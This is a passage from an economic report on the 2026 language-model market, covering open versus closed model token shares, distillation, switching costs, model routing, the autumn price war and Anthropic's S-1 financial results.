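| 19 January 2026 | 4.6 trillion tokens | 2.9 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.2 trillion | 44.8 trillion | 23% |

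In six months, use of the four laboratories' closed models almost tripled, while use of all other models rose more than 15-fold. Most of that other use was of open models, though some was of closed models from other companies. Open models' share of OpenRouter tokens rose from 26.8 to 71.7 percent in the year to November, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a machine-written summary of an announcement by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models alone handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week that ended on 22 November.

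A closed model's share of tokens can fall without its sales falling. Suppose a firm buys 100 million tokens a month from a closed laboratory at $2 per million, then starts a new project that uses 300 million tokens a month from an open model at 25 cents per million. The closed model's share of the firm's tokens drops from 100 to 25 percent, but the laboratory still earns $200 a month, and the open model's hosts earn $75.

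In August 2026, open models handled 56 percent of Vercel's tokens but received only 14 percent of spending, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). The average closed-model token therefore cost about eight times as much as the average open one. By October, open models' share of tokens had passed 70 percent, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

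Spending on OpenRouter grew much more slowly than use. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid tokens rose 44-fold, spending rose 7.6-fold, and the average price fell 83 percent. In the last four weeks of that period, tokens grew 39 percent and spending hardly changed, which implies that the average price fell by about 28 percent.

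Zhang and Zhang argue that cheaper tokens can increase total spending, but this requires a 1 percent price cut to raise use by more than 1 percent. EconoTimes puts the increase at 5.5 percent in the second quarter and 1.2 percent in the fourth, so by November growth in use was barely making up for lower prices. The average price also falls when customers move to cheaper models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of price cuts, but they do suggest that laboratories can't count on extra volume to make up for shrinking margins.

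OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handled about 1 percent or less of the market in 2025. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that the company's own revenue reached $140 million a year in July 2026. If all of that came from the 5.5 percent fee it charged in late 2025, customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year through it. The whole market was already many times that size in 2025.

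OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for comparing and switching models, so they probably use open ones more than other buyers do. Large companies often buy directly from the developers of closed models, and ChatGPT subscriptions don't appear in the data. On the other hand, the data also leave out companies that run open models on their own computers. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". OpenRouter's data are therefore better evidence of what buyers do when switching models is easy than of what the average buyer does.

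### Why firms give weights away

Open-weight models will continue to cap prices only if somebody keeps publishing good ones. Taboga uses the history of open-source software to explain one lasting motive for doing so. A firm that controls something scarce, such as computing infrastructure or access to customers, gains when the products used alongside it become cheap. Free web-server software helped build the commercial internet, which increased demand for paid databases and cloud computing. Amazon and Alibaba rent out servers and Nvidia sells chips, so all three can profit from open models even if they earn nothing from the weights.

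Laboratories such as Moonshot and Zhipu have no such business to rely on. But a laboratory that is behind loses little revenue by publishing its weights, because it could not charge much for the model, and it may gain users and investors. An open developer that overtook the closed ones would lose its whole price premium by publishing, so it would have a strong reason to stop. This may help keep open models close behind the frontier without passing it. Developers can also change their policies for other reasons, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

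### What distillation can copy

Followers can stay close partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. Taboga reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude, using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and said they focused on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, the areas where Moonshot's Kimi K3 later had its best results. No court has ruled on the claims, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3.

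Answers to single questions are the easiest thing to copy. Long tasks are harder, because the student learns only from situations that the teacher got into. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made, it is in a situation for which it has no examples. Taboga gives the chance of at least one such departure as:

1 − (1 − ε)^T

Here ε is the chance that the student departs from the teacher's path at each step, and T is the number of steps. If ε is 1 percent, the student departs at least once in about 10 percent of 10-step tasks and 87 percent of 200-step tasks. The formula assumes that departures are independent, and not every departure ruins a task. But a student that only imitates a model trained by reinforcement learning hasn't practiced recovering from its own mistakes, as that model has.

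Closed laboratories can hide the most useful training material by showing customers only a summary of a reasoning model's intermediate steps. They can also slow down or block accounts that appear to be collecting answers automatically.

A follower can get around part of this by starting with distillation and then doing its own reinforcement learning, but that takes computing power. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when its writer joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand machines' worth of advanced chips. Distillation therefore probably helps followers more with short questions than with the long agent tasks for which buyers pay the most.

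### Who pays for the next open model

The competition that makes open models cheap also makes it hard for their developers to recover training costs. When a customer buys DeepSeek's V3 from another host, that host doesn't have to pay DeepSeek. Moonshot had yearly revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, according to Taboga, and investors will have to fund much of its spending on future models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

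Governments may cover part of the cost. Chinese laboratories can draw on state-guided investment funds, public computing centers and vouchers for computing power. Taboga warns against treating any model's low price as evidence of a subsidy, because good engineering and commercial strategy can also explain it.

Governments can also weaken the cap by restricting the use of Chinese models. Australia and the Czech Republic have restricted DeepSeek's products on government systems, and the US Congress has considered a bill to stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI. A buyer limited to American open models must compare closed models with Ergo instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's figures, that lengthens the closed labs' lead from 93 days to 177.

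If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, hosts could still sell the existing models, so the price of what open models can do today would stay low. But open models would quickly do less to limit the price of newer abilities. At the pace Mozilla measured, after a year without a better open model, the best closed models could do tasks about eight times as long as the best open one could, up from 1.74 times.

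## How easily can buyers switch models or divide work among several?

A rival model holds down a laboratory's price only if customers could switch to it. Many could do so in seconds. Woolf points out that a programmer can change models with a toggle in coding tools such as OpenCode and Zed, or by editing one line in software that uses OpenRouter. Yet among business customers of Microsoft's cloud service who used several models in June 2025, most gave more than 90 percent of their work to one model.

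### Why connecting to a new model is easy

A program that uses a language model sends it text and gets text back, so one model can usually replace another. A company that buys directly from three laboratories still has to manage a separate technical format, bill and set of outages for each. Aggregators such as OpenRouter take over most of that work by selling hundreds of models through a single interface and account. If a model goes down, the aggregator can send the request to a substitute the customer chose in advance.

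Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion. The reporter tried a smaller competitor, TrustedRouter, and was using a DeepSeek model in under 30 seconds.

Some customers want to be able to switch models even if they don't plan to. Florian Douetteau, who runs the AI software company Dataiku, told Goldman (2026) in *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* that restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable model had made companies around the world reconsider relying on one supplier. One large company's technology chief had described learning late on a Friday that a model behind a critical process might not be available on Monday.

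### What ties a customer to a model

Taboga lists several things besides the model itself that are hard for a company to move when it switches models. One is its collection of prompts, the instructions it gives the model, which over time fill up with fixes for one model's habits. If a company has told a long-winded model to keep its answers short, the same instruction may make a terse model leave out things that customers need. The tests a company uses to check its model's work have often been shaped by the same habits. Stored conversations, and whatever an assistant has learned from them about its user, don't transfer easily either.

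Agents are even harder to replace. A coding agent such as Claude Code has permission to read and change a company's programs, and it connects to other systems that each have their own passwords and access rules. A replacement needs the same permissions and connections, and security staff may have to approve it first. Banks, hospitals and government offices also need a contract that covers how the supplier handles their data and who is liable if something goes wrong. Downloaded model weights come with no such contract, though a firm that hosts the model can offer one.

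Most of these costs arise once and depend little on how much a customer uses the model. Suppose switching takes $60,000 of staff time and cuts the bill by 90 percent. A company that spends $100,000 a month on its model would recover the money in about 20 days, while one that spends $1,000 a month would need five and a half years, by which time both models would be long out of date. Small companies may have less to move, but switching costs still protect a laboratory's income from them better than its income from its largest customers.

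### Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with about 25 employees, sells AI assistants that manage email and calendars. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said Anthropic was by far the company's largest expense, bigger than payroll, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). In May and June 2026, Lindy moved most of its traffic from Claude and Gemini models to DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The cost of running that traffic fell by about 90 percent, and Crivello said the company had saved millions of dollars.

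In *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, Škvorc gives an insider's account of how Lindy switched models. Changing the model's name in the software was easy, but Lindy's engineers first replayed real tasks on several candidate models. They found that the same model could score differently depending on which firm hosted it, perhaps because some hosts ran compressed versions. They then adjusted their prompts until DeepSeek's scores roughly matched those of the old models. After that, they gave DeepSeek to a small share of users, including their own staff, and expanded its use while watching whether customers stayed.

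Lindy needed the slow rollout because the earlier tests could miss serious problems. Another open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, had done well in those tests, but when Lindy tried it on a few customers, one complained that the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight. Lindy also kept Claude Sonnet for users who ask for it and for some harder work.

Škvorc gives no figure for the engineers' time, but a company that has built such tests can reuse them, so its next switch should cost less. Crivello said he would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions*. Lindy is probably an easier case than most because it had a very large bill for its size, already knew how to test models, and had no corporate purchasing department to satisfy.

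### How much customers switched in 2025

The economists Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng studied switching across thousands of customers in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Their OpenRouter data include daily prices and token counts for hundreds of models up to December 2025, but little information about individual buyers. Their data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, record which models each business customer used each day from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure offered a narrower choice of models than OpenRouter, and most of the closed models its customers used came from OpenAI.

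The leading models on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. The ten most popular in December handled about 60 percent of the platform's tokens, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year.

Much of this turnover happened without customers leaving one laboratory for another. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost hardly any use. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a large share of use within a week of its release in August, helped by a free offer in the coding tool Roo Code. But use of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, continued on its previous trend, so Grok seems to have attracted mostly new work.

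Customers also preferred different models for different jobs. Google's models led in just over half of the 12 uses the economists tracked, including translation, law and marketing, while programmers favored Anthropic's until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived. Programmers chose more capable models, which averaged 0.51 on the study's intelligence index, compared with 0.32 for models used in translation.

Within a single use, the market was less competitive than it looked as a whole. The economists measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Translation scored nearly 8,000. Programming scored between 3,000 and 5,000, about the same as a market split equally among two or three firms. A laboratory can therefore have a modest share of all tokens but face few real competitors for a particular job.

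### How strongly customers respond to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 percent. It is hard to estimate for language models because the prices of closed models rarely change, and because better models cost more and attract more use, so a simple comparison makes buyers look indifferent to price.

The four economists avoided this problem by comparing different hosts of the same open-weight model. If two firms sell the same DeepSeek model on the same day and one cuts its price, the model's quality can't explain why that firm then gains customers. They also controlled for lasting differences between hosts and for changes in speed. They found an elasticity of 1.11, so a host that cut its price by 1 percent sold about 1.11 percent more tokens. When they didn't control for differences between models and hosts, the estimate was 0.55.

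This is a surprisingly weak response for identical models on a site where anyone can compare prices. Under the standard pricing formula, a seller that always faced an elasticity of 1.11 would maximize profit by charging about ten times its running cost. Hosts with many competitors could hardly charge that much, so customers probably respond more over months than from day to day. The economists add that some of the response may come from OpenRouter automatically favoring cheaper hosts, rather than from customers' decisions.

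The figure also doesn't measure how readily customers switch models. Lisk (2026) tried to estimate that in a New York University student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, using data from August 2025 to February 2026. Because the prices of individual models barely moved, Lisk sorted each developer's models into flagship, mid-range and cheap groups and tracked each group's average price.

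When the price of a closed group rose by 10 percent, use of another closed group rose by about 1.3 percent, but use of an open group rose by less than 0.1 percent. Likewise, when an open group's price rose, use of other open groups increased more than use of closed groups. Closed laboratories therefore seemed to compete mainly with one another. The estimates are rough, partly because a group's average price also changes when customers switch between its models. They also describe small price changes, whereas Lindy responded to a tenfold difference. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose sharply soon after Lisk's data ended.

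### How many models a firm uses

Using several suppliers at once, which economists call multi-homing, lets a buyer shift work without a full migration. In mid-2023, more than three quarters of Azure's business customers used only one model in a given month, but two years later slightly more than half did. Most of the firms that used several models still sent over 90 percent of their tokens to one of them, which economists studying the data interpret as mostly trying models out. A substantial minority, however, used a second model for at least 15 percent of their work.

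Azure's records can understate or overstate how much firms divide their work among suppliers. A firm that bought OpenAI's models through Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear to use one supplier. A firm that used two of OpenAI's models would count as multi-homing even though it depended entirely on OpenAI.

OpenRouter's data suggest more variety. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that people who used the coding tools Cline and Roo Code chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often but also used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's models heavily. These are totals for thousands of programmers, though, and each may have had a single favorite. Many stayed with Claude even though it cost more than Gemini ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60 percent, compared with 73). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the benchmark didn't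 measure, or that it worked better with particular tools.

In 2026 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by three of the four economists. It uses only OpenRouter data, and its abstract no longer lists the price elasticity or multi-homing among the findings. The 90 percent figure thus describes one cloud service in mid-2025, before routing became popular. The pattern may have persisted, however. In August 2026 Tomás Hernando Kofman, who runs the routing company Not Diamond, told Goldman that most companies still used the most powerful model for everything, though he has a commercial interest in seeing this as wasteful.

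### How routing works

A router is software that chooses a model for each request, usually to save money. It makes multi-homing practical because nobody has to make that choice by hand. Routers have two main designs.

A cascade tries the cheap model first:

1. The router sends the request to the cheapest model.
2. A scoring program estimates how likely the answer is to be right.
3. If the score is high enough, the customer gets that answer.
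4. If not, the router sends the request to a more expensive model and checks again, until an answer passes or no models remain.

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) introduced a system that divides queries among models, at a time when some models cost a hundred times as much as others. In tests, the system matched the accuracy of the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98 percent lower cost.

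The other design predicts which model will be good enough before any of them answers. RouteLLM, a 2024 system, learned to do this from records of which answers people preferred. A predictive router avoids paying for failed first attempts, but it has to choose a model from the request alone.

*SWE-Router* (2026) gives a common rule for choosing between two models, which weighs each one's chance of success against its cost. In terms of money, the router picks the model with the higher value of:

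chance of success × value of a success − cost

Suppose a cheap model succeeds 90 percent of the time for 1 cent per attempt, and the best model succeeds 95 percent of the time for 50 cents. If a success is worth $5, the cheap model returns an average of $4.49 per attempt after its price, compared with $4.25 for the best model. If a success is worth $20, the best model returns more, $18.50 compared with $17.99. A router with good estimates will therefore send valuable work to the best model even when the improvement is small.

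### What routing does to the leader's sales

Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, and the best model costs 50 cents per task, or $500 in total. A cheap model can do 800 of them equally well for 1 cent each. The table shows what the company pays if it sends only the other 200 to the best model.

| Method | Paid for best model | Paid for cheap model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for everything | $500 | $0 | $500 |
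| Predictive router, no mistakes | $100 | $8 | $108 |
| Cascade, no mistakes | $100 | $10 | $110 |

The cascade costs $2 more because the cheap model also attempts the 200 hard tasks. In either case, the bill falls by 78 percent, and the leading laboratory loses 80 percent of its sales to this customer. But that laboratory still receives nearly all the money the customer spends. Even if the cheap model became free, the bill would fall only from $108 to $100.

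If each task costs the leader 20 cents to run, its profit from the customer drops from $300 to $60, but its margin on each hard task is still 30 cents. The leader may even be able to raise that margin, as with the securities trades in the earlier example, because it no longer has any easy tasks to lose.

The leader keeps this premium only if no other laboratory does the hard tasks equally well. A router can compare two frontier models as easily as it compares a frontier model with a cheap one. If a rival matches the leader on the 200 hard tasks and charges 49 cents, the router can move all of them to the rival at once, without the company planning a migration. But routing makes models closer substitutes, so a leader that is even slightly better may get every hard task if the router detects the difference.

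Laboratories can also try to keep the easy work by offering cheaper models of their own, and OpenAI built routing into GPT-5. If a laboratory's own cheap model did the 800 easy tasks for 1 cent each, the laboratory would keep all of the customer's work but still lose $392 of the original $500.

### Why real savings are smaller

The example assumes that easy and hard tasks are equally long. If the hard ones use five times as many tokens, each costs $2.50 on the best model, and using that model for every task costs $900. Routing reduces the bill to $508, a saving of 44 percent instead of 78 percent. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A router sends only 2 percent of requests to a model 25 times as expensive, which should cut the bill about 17-fold. But if those requests are 100 times as long as the rest,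 the bill falls by less than a third.

The router also has to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, which it can't do from each model's average success rate. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that gets 90 percent of tasks right, a frontier model that gets 99 percent right, and a customer who needs 98 percent. If the router can't identify which tasks the cheap model will get wrong, it has to send 89 percent of all tasks to the frontier model. At the prices in the example above, that would save only $54 out of $500.

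A model can also meet a target for average accuracy and still make dangerous mistakes. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right 99 percent of the time but fails every question about a certain kind of drug interaction, which could harm patients. A careful buyer would route all such questions to the best model, and so would keep paying a premium for the work where mistakes matter most.

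*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) compared several routers with using GPT-5 for everything. The best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7 percent lower cost. FrugalGPT's cascade saved little, if any, money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's automatic router scored 24.7 percent worse than GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models.

These savings are far below FrugalGPT's original 98 percent, partly because Li and colleagues left out tests that leading models had nearly mastered. That removed much of the easy work where a router saves money, so an ordinary business might save more. Companies told Goldman that routing had cut their costs by up to 30 percent. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, cites a larger saving at the telephone company AT&T, where the cost of some tasks fell by as much as 56 percent after it adopted a router, with a 2 percent drop in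 quality. AT&T's programmers still used frontier models to write complex code but moved simpler jobs, such as summarizing code, to open models.

Routers also miss most of what they could gain by combining models. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), Li and colleagues tested one group of routers on 20 small models. The best single model averaged 68.0 percent, and the best router averaged 71.9 percent. A perfect router, which picks a model with the right answer whenever there is one, would have scored 91.6 percent.

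Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found the same problem with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The best setups fell between 10.6 and 29.4 percentage points short of a perfect router. The top five methods were almost tied, and one of them just finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are good in general. Routers do badly on questions that only a few models can answer, which made up 14 percent of one benchmark but caused about 65 percent of the shortfall. Ten times as much training data and other improvements to training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

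Unfamiliar work is even harder to route. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) reports that a small RouteLLM-style classifier gave fair value on the kinds of coding task it was trained on but could barely handle new kinds.

### Why agents are harder to route

A router often can't tell from an agent's first instruction how hard the job will be. *SWE-Router* notes that a bug report may not reveal which files are involved or how far the agent will have to search. The agent finds this out during its first few steps, so a router could make a better choice of model by waiting until then. Lu and colleagues likewise suggest that routers may need to see part of a model's attempt.

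But switching to a cheaper model in the middle of a task can cost more than staying with the expensive one. *TurnCost* (2026) explains that the new model has to process the whole conversation from the beginning, while the old one can reread its stored copy at a large discount. Suppose an agent using Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has a 200,000-token conversation and writes 500 more tokens in the next step. At the prices Woolf lists, that step costs 7.5 cents with Fable but 40.5 cents with OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, because Sol has no stored copy yet.

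Once Sol has processed the conversation, each further step costs 2.5 cents, which is 5 cents less than with Fable. Even if Sol does the job equally well, the switch starts to save money only after about seven more steps. Switching is worthwhile if 100 steps remain but wastes money if the agent is nearly finished, and the router may not be able to predict how many steps are left.

One solution is for the router to choose a model when the task begins and keep it until the end, as TRACE-Router does. This preserves the discount on stored text, but the router has to choose when it knows least about the task. If a failed attempt would be expensive, the buyer has good reason to start with the best model and stay with it. The leading laboratory then also gets paid for tasks a cheaper model could have finished.

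## What did the 2026 price war do to the leading laboratories' earnings?

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, while it and OpenAI were cutting the prices of many of their models. But Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, after a profit in the second. These accounts, which Anthropic published because it was about to sell shares to the public, give the clearest view so far of how a leading laboratory fares when its rivals cut prices.

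### How prices moved

Language model prices rose at the start of 2026 before falling. *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the cuts started in China. In late May, DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent. The phone maker Xiaomi then cut prices for its MiMo models by up to 99 percent, and in mid-June Tencent's cloud service halved its price for a model made by the start-up MiniMax.

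Also in June, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering large price cuts to win customers from Anthropic. In *怎么看 Anthropic 与 OpenAI 要展开价格战？*, a commentary on a Chinese financial site, 第四维的梦想 doubted that prices would fall much for business customers, arguing that computing and electricity are expensive and that businesses will pay more for the best model. Within two months, OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent.

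The table sorts the prices Woolf lists into tiers. The last column shows what the coding session from the earlier example, in which an agent rereads 5 million cached tokens and writes 50,000, would cost at those prices.

| Tier | Model | Announced (2026) | Input, per million tokens | Output | Cache read | Coding session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Claude Fable 5 | June | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $7.50 |
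| Top | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $3.75 |
| Top | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $7.50 |
| Middle | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | $5 | $30 | $0.50 | $4.00 |
| Middle | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | $2 | $10 | $0.20 | $1.50 |
| Middle | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $3.75 |
| Middle | GPT-5.6 Sol, reduced | 21 August | $4 | $20 | $0.40 | $3.00 |
| Middle | GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $2 | $10 | $0.20 | $1.50 |
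| Middle | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Middle | GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Small | DeepSeek V4 Flash | April | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.0028 | $0.03 |
| Small | GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June | $1 | $6 | $0.10 | $0.80 |
| Small | GPT-5.6 Luna, reduced | 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $0.16 |
| Small | GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.08 |

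In three months, the price of the session fell 75 percent on OpenAI's middle model and about 90 percent on its small one. Anthropic cut its prices less. It had planned to raise the price of Sonnet 5 after an introductory period, but announced in August that the launch price would be permanent.

Input and output prices for the most capable models didn't change. OpenAI launched Astra at $10 for input and $50 for output, matching Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.1 instead of undercutting them. Astra's cache reads cost four times as much as Fable's, which made the same agent session twice as expensive. Two sellers in an all-out price war for the same customers would be unlikely to set prices this way, so the war had not fully reached this tier in early September.

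But neither flagship stayed far ahead of the cheaper models for long. Three weeks after Fable 5.1, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said performed at the same level. The session cost $2.00 with Opus 5.5, down from $3.75 with Fable 5.1. GPT-6.1 Sol came out 26 days after Astra. Woolf, who has used both, found their performance comparable, and the session cost $1.00 with Sol instead of $7.50 with Astra. The laboratories could still charge $10 and $50 for their best models, but by the end of September customers could get most of what that price had bought early in the month from the same companies for much less.

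### Lower costs or rivalry?

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were passing on savings, according to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI credited "improvements in caching and inference" for the lower price of GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic said Opus 5.5 was its most efficient model. Ramp economist Ara Kharazian told the same reporters that the two companies were in a price war that was reducing their ability to profit from AI.

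These explanations are compatible, since lower costs allow a seller to cut prices and competition forces it to. A seller without rivals usually keeps part of any cost saving. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, it passes on exactly half. The question is therefore how much of the saving the laboratories would have kept without rivals.

The timing suggests that rivalry drove the price cuts. The Journal's sources said in June that OpenAI was considering cuts to get ahead of similar ones it expected from Anthropic. Three months later, the two companies released GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 within hours of each other. Both were preparing to sell shares and, as Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) points out, needed to show investors a sustainable business, so they had a reason to protect their margins. They gave up revenue anyway,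 which suggests that they feared losing customers more than lower margins.

DeepSeek's case is similar. V4-Pro was already on sale when DeepSeek cut its price in May, so the computing it saved over earlier models can't explain the cut. A technician told Global Times that the V4 models needed 27 percent as much computing as the previous generation, which would justify a price about 73 percent below that generation's. The May cut was close to that size, but it was a cut from V4-Pro's own earlier price.

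If costs had fallen as fast as prices, the laboratories' margins would have survived intact. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check.

### Anthropic's results

Companies must publish their finances and risks before listing shares in the United States. Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter. The table uses figures from the two filings, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The growth rates for the first two quarters come from Hobart's *Understanding Anthropic* (2026).

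| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1,667 million | +$974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | Not reported here | 19% | 15% |

The second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but that figure is a poor measure of its business because most of the loss reflects the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Accounting rules treat the notes as a debt that grows with their value.

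Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to two expenses: $5.0 billion for computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin excludes both this charge and share-based pay. On that basis, Anthropic earned about $2.5 billion, up slightly from $2.2 billion the quarter before, on much higher sales.

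Lower prices had a measurable but small effect on Anthropic's revenue. The company estimates that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so other changes, chiefly higher usage, must have added about $6 billion.

The price cuts affected profit more than sales. If customers would have bought just as much at the old prices, the extra $600 million would have been nearly all profit, and the adjusted margin would have been about 18 percent instead of 15. Price cuts could account for three of the four points the margin lost. Nolan attributes the decline mainly to expensive short-term computing. These explanations could both be right if other costs, such as salaries, grew more slowly than sales and offset part of the decline.

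The $600 million also excludes customers who moved to a cheaper model or another laboratory. Opus 5.5, which had the broadest of Anthropic's price cuts, was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter. Most of the cost of that cut, and most of the savings from the model's lower computing needs, will appear in the fourth-quarter accounts.

### Why margins had been rising

Anthropic's margins improved quickly until the summer of 2026. It spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Those costs probably include training new models as well as serving customers. If so, the margin on serving customers was wider than the remaining 45 percent.

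Anthropic attributed the improvement to computing capacity it had committed to in advance. As sales grew, it earned more from capacity whose cost didn't depend on customer usage. Kahn (2026), in *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1*, reports that revenue per dollar spent on computing rose by 50 percent between the first and second quarters.

Fixed costs have the opposite effect when prices fall. According to Kedrosky's *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (2026), about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from customers who pay by usage. If the same was true in the third quarter, a further 19 percent fall in usage prices would have wiped out the adjusted profit, unless customers used more or Anthropic's costs fell. The average price that Ramp's customers paid Anthropic fell by about that much in late summer, partly because of what they chose to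 buy. Anthropic still made an adjusted profit because usage was growing so fast.

Anthropic warns investors that this may not continue. It expects margins to shrink when it starts paying for new data centers before they earn their full revenue, and it lists price competition as a threat to its ability to stay profitable. The new capacity could also make the price war worse. In Kreps and Scheinkman's example, firms that had sold all their capacity gained nothing by undercutting each other, but a laboratory with idle chips that it must pay for anyway gains from a sale at almost any price.

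### What customers did

The earlier discussion of pricing power proposed testing it by watching what happens when one laboratory raises its prices and an equally good rival doesn't. The autumn of 2026 came close to the reverse case, in which one laboratory cuts its prices and its rival doesn't. In July, a coding session cost about the same on Opus 5 as on GPT-5.6 Sol. By the end of September, Anthropic's middle model cost twice as much as OpenAI's.

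Some customers moved work from Anthropic to OpenAI. At Rippling, a maker of personnel software, Anthropic's models did 57 percent of the coding work of hundreds of engineers in May, and OpenAI's did 16 percent. By late October, OpenAI's models did most of it, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that OpenAI gave discounts to the coding platform Replit, the online school DataCamp and an American bank.

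But price wasn't the only thing that changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's growth slowed mainly because its models had become less attractive relative to others. He says users had disliked several versions of Opus, some worried about how Fable retained their data, and Astra was impressive. If he is right, Anthropic lost ground partly because its lead in quality had shrunk, and it could win customers back with a better model without matching OpenAI's prices.

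*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. Customers evidently move to new models quickly, so a laboratory that stopped improving its models could lose most of its sales within a year. The figure includes cheaper new models as well as flagships, so it shows demand for recent models more than for the most capable one.

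Anthropic's existing customers were also spending more. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even counting those who had left. Most of that growth came before the price war, so it can't show how many of them would stay through a long one.

The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic was reluctant to give discounts to large customers that had used up the tokens they bought, while OpenAI was more flexible. Anthropic's reluctance could be a sign of pricing power, but it could equally be a sign that the company was short of computing power, since a company renting expensive chips at short notice has little reason to sell extra tokens cheaply. New data centers would end a shortage but would not remove pricing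 power.

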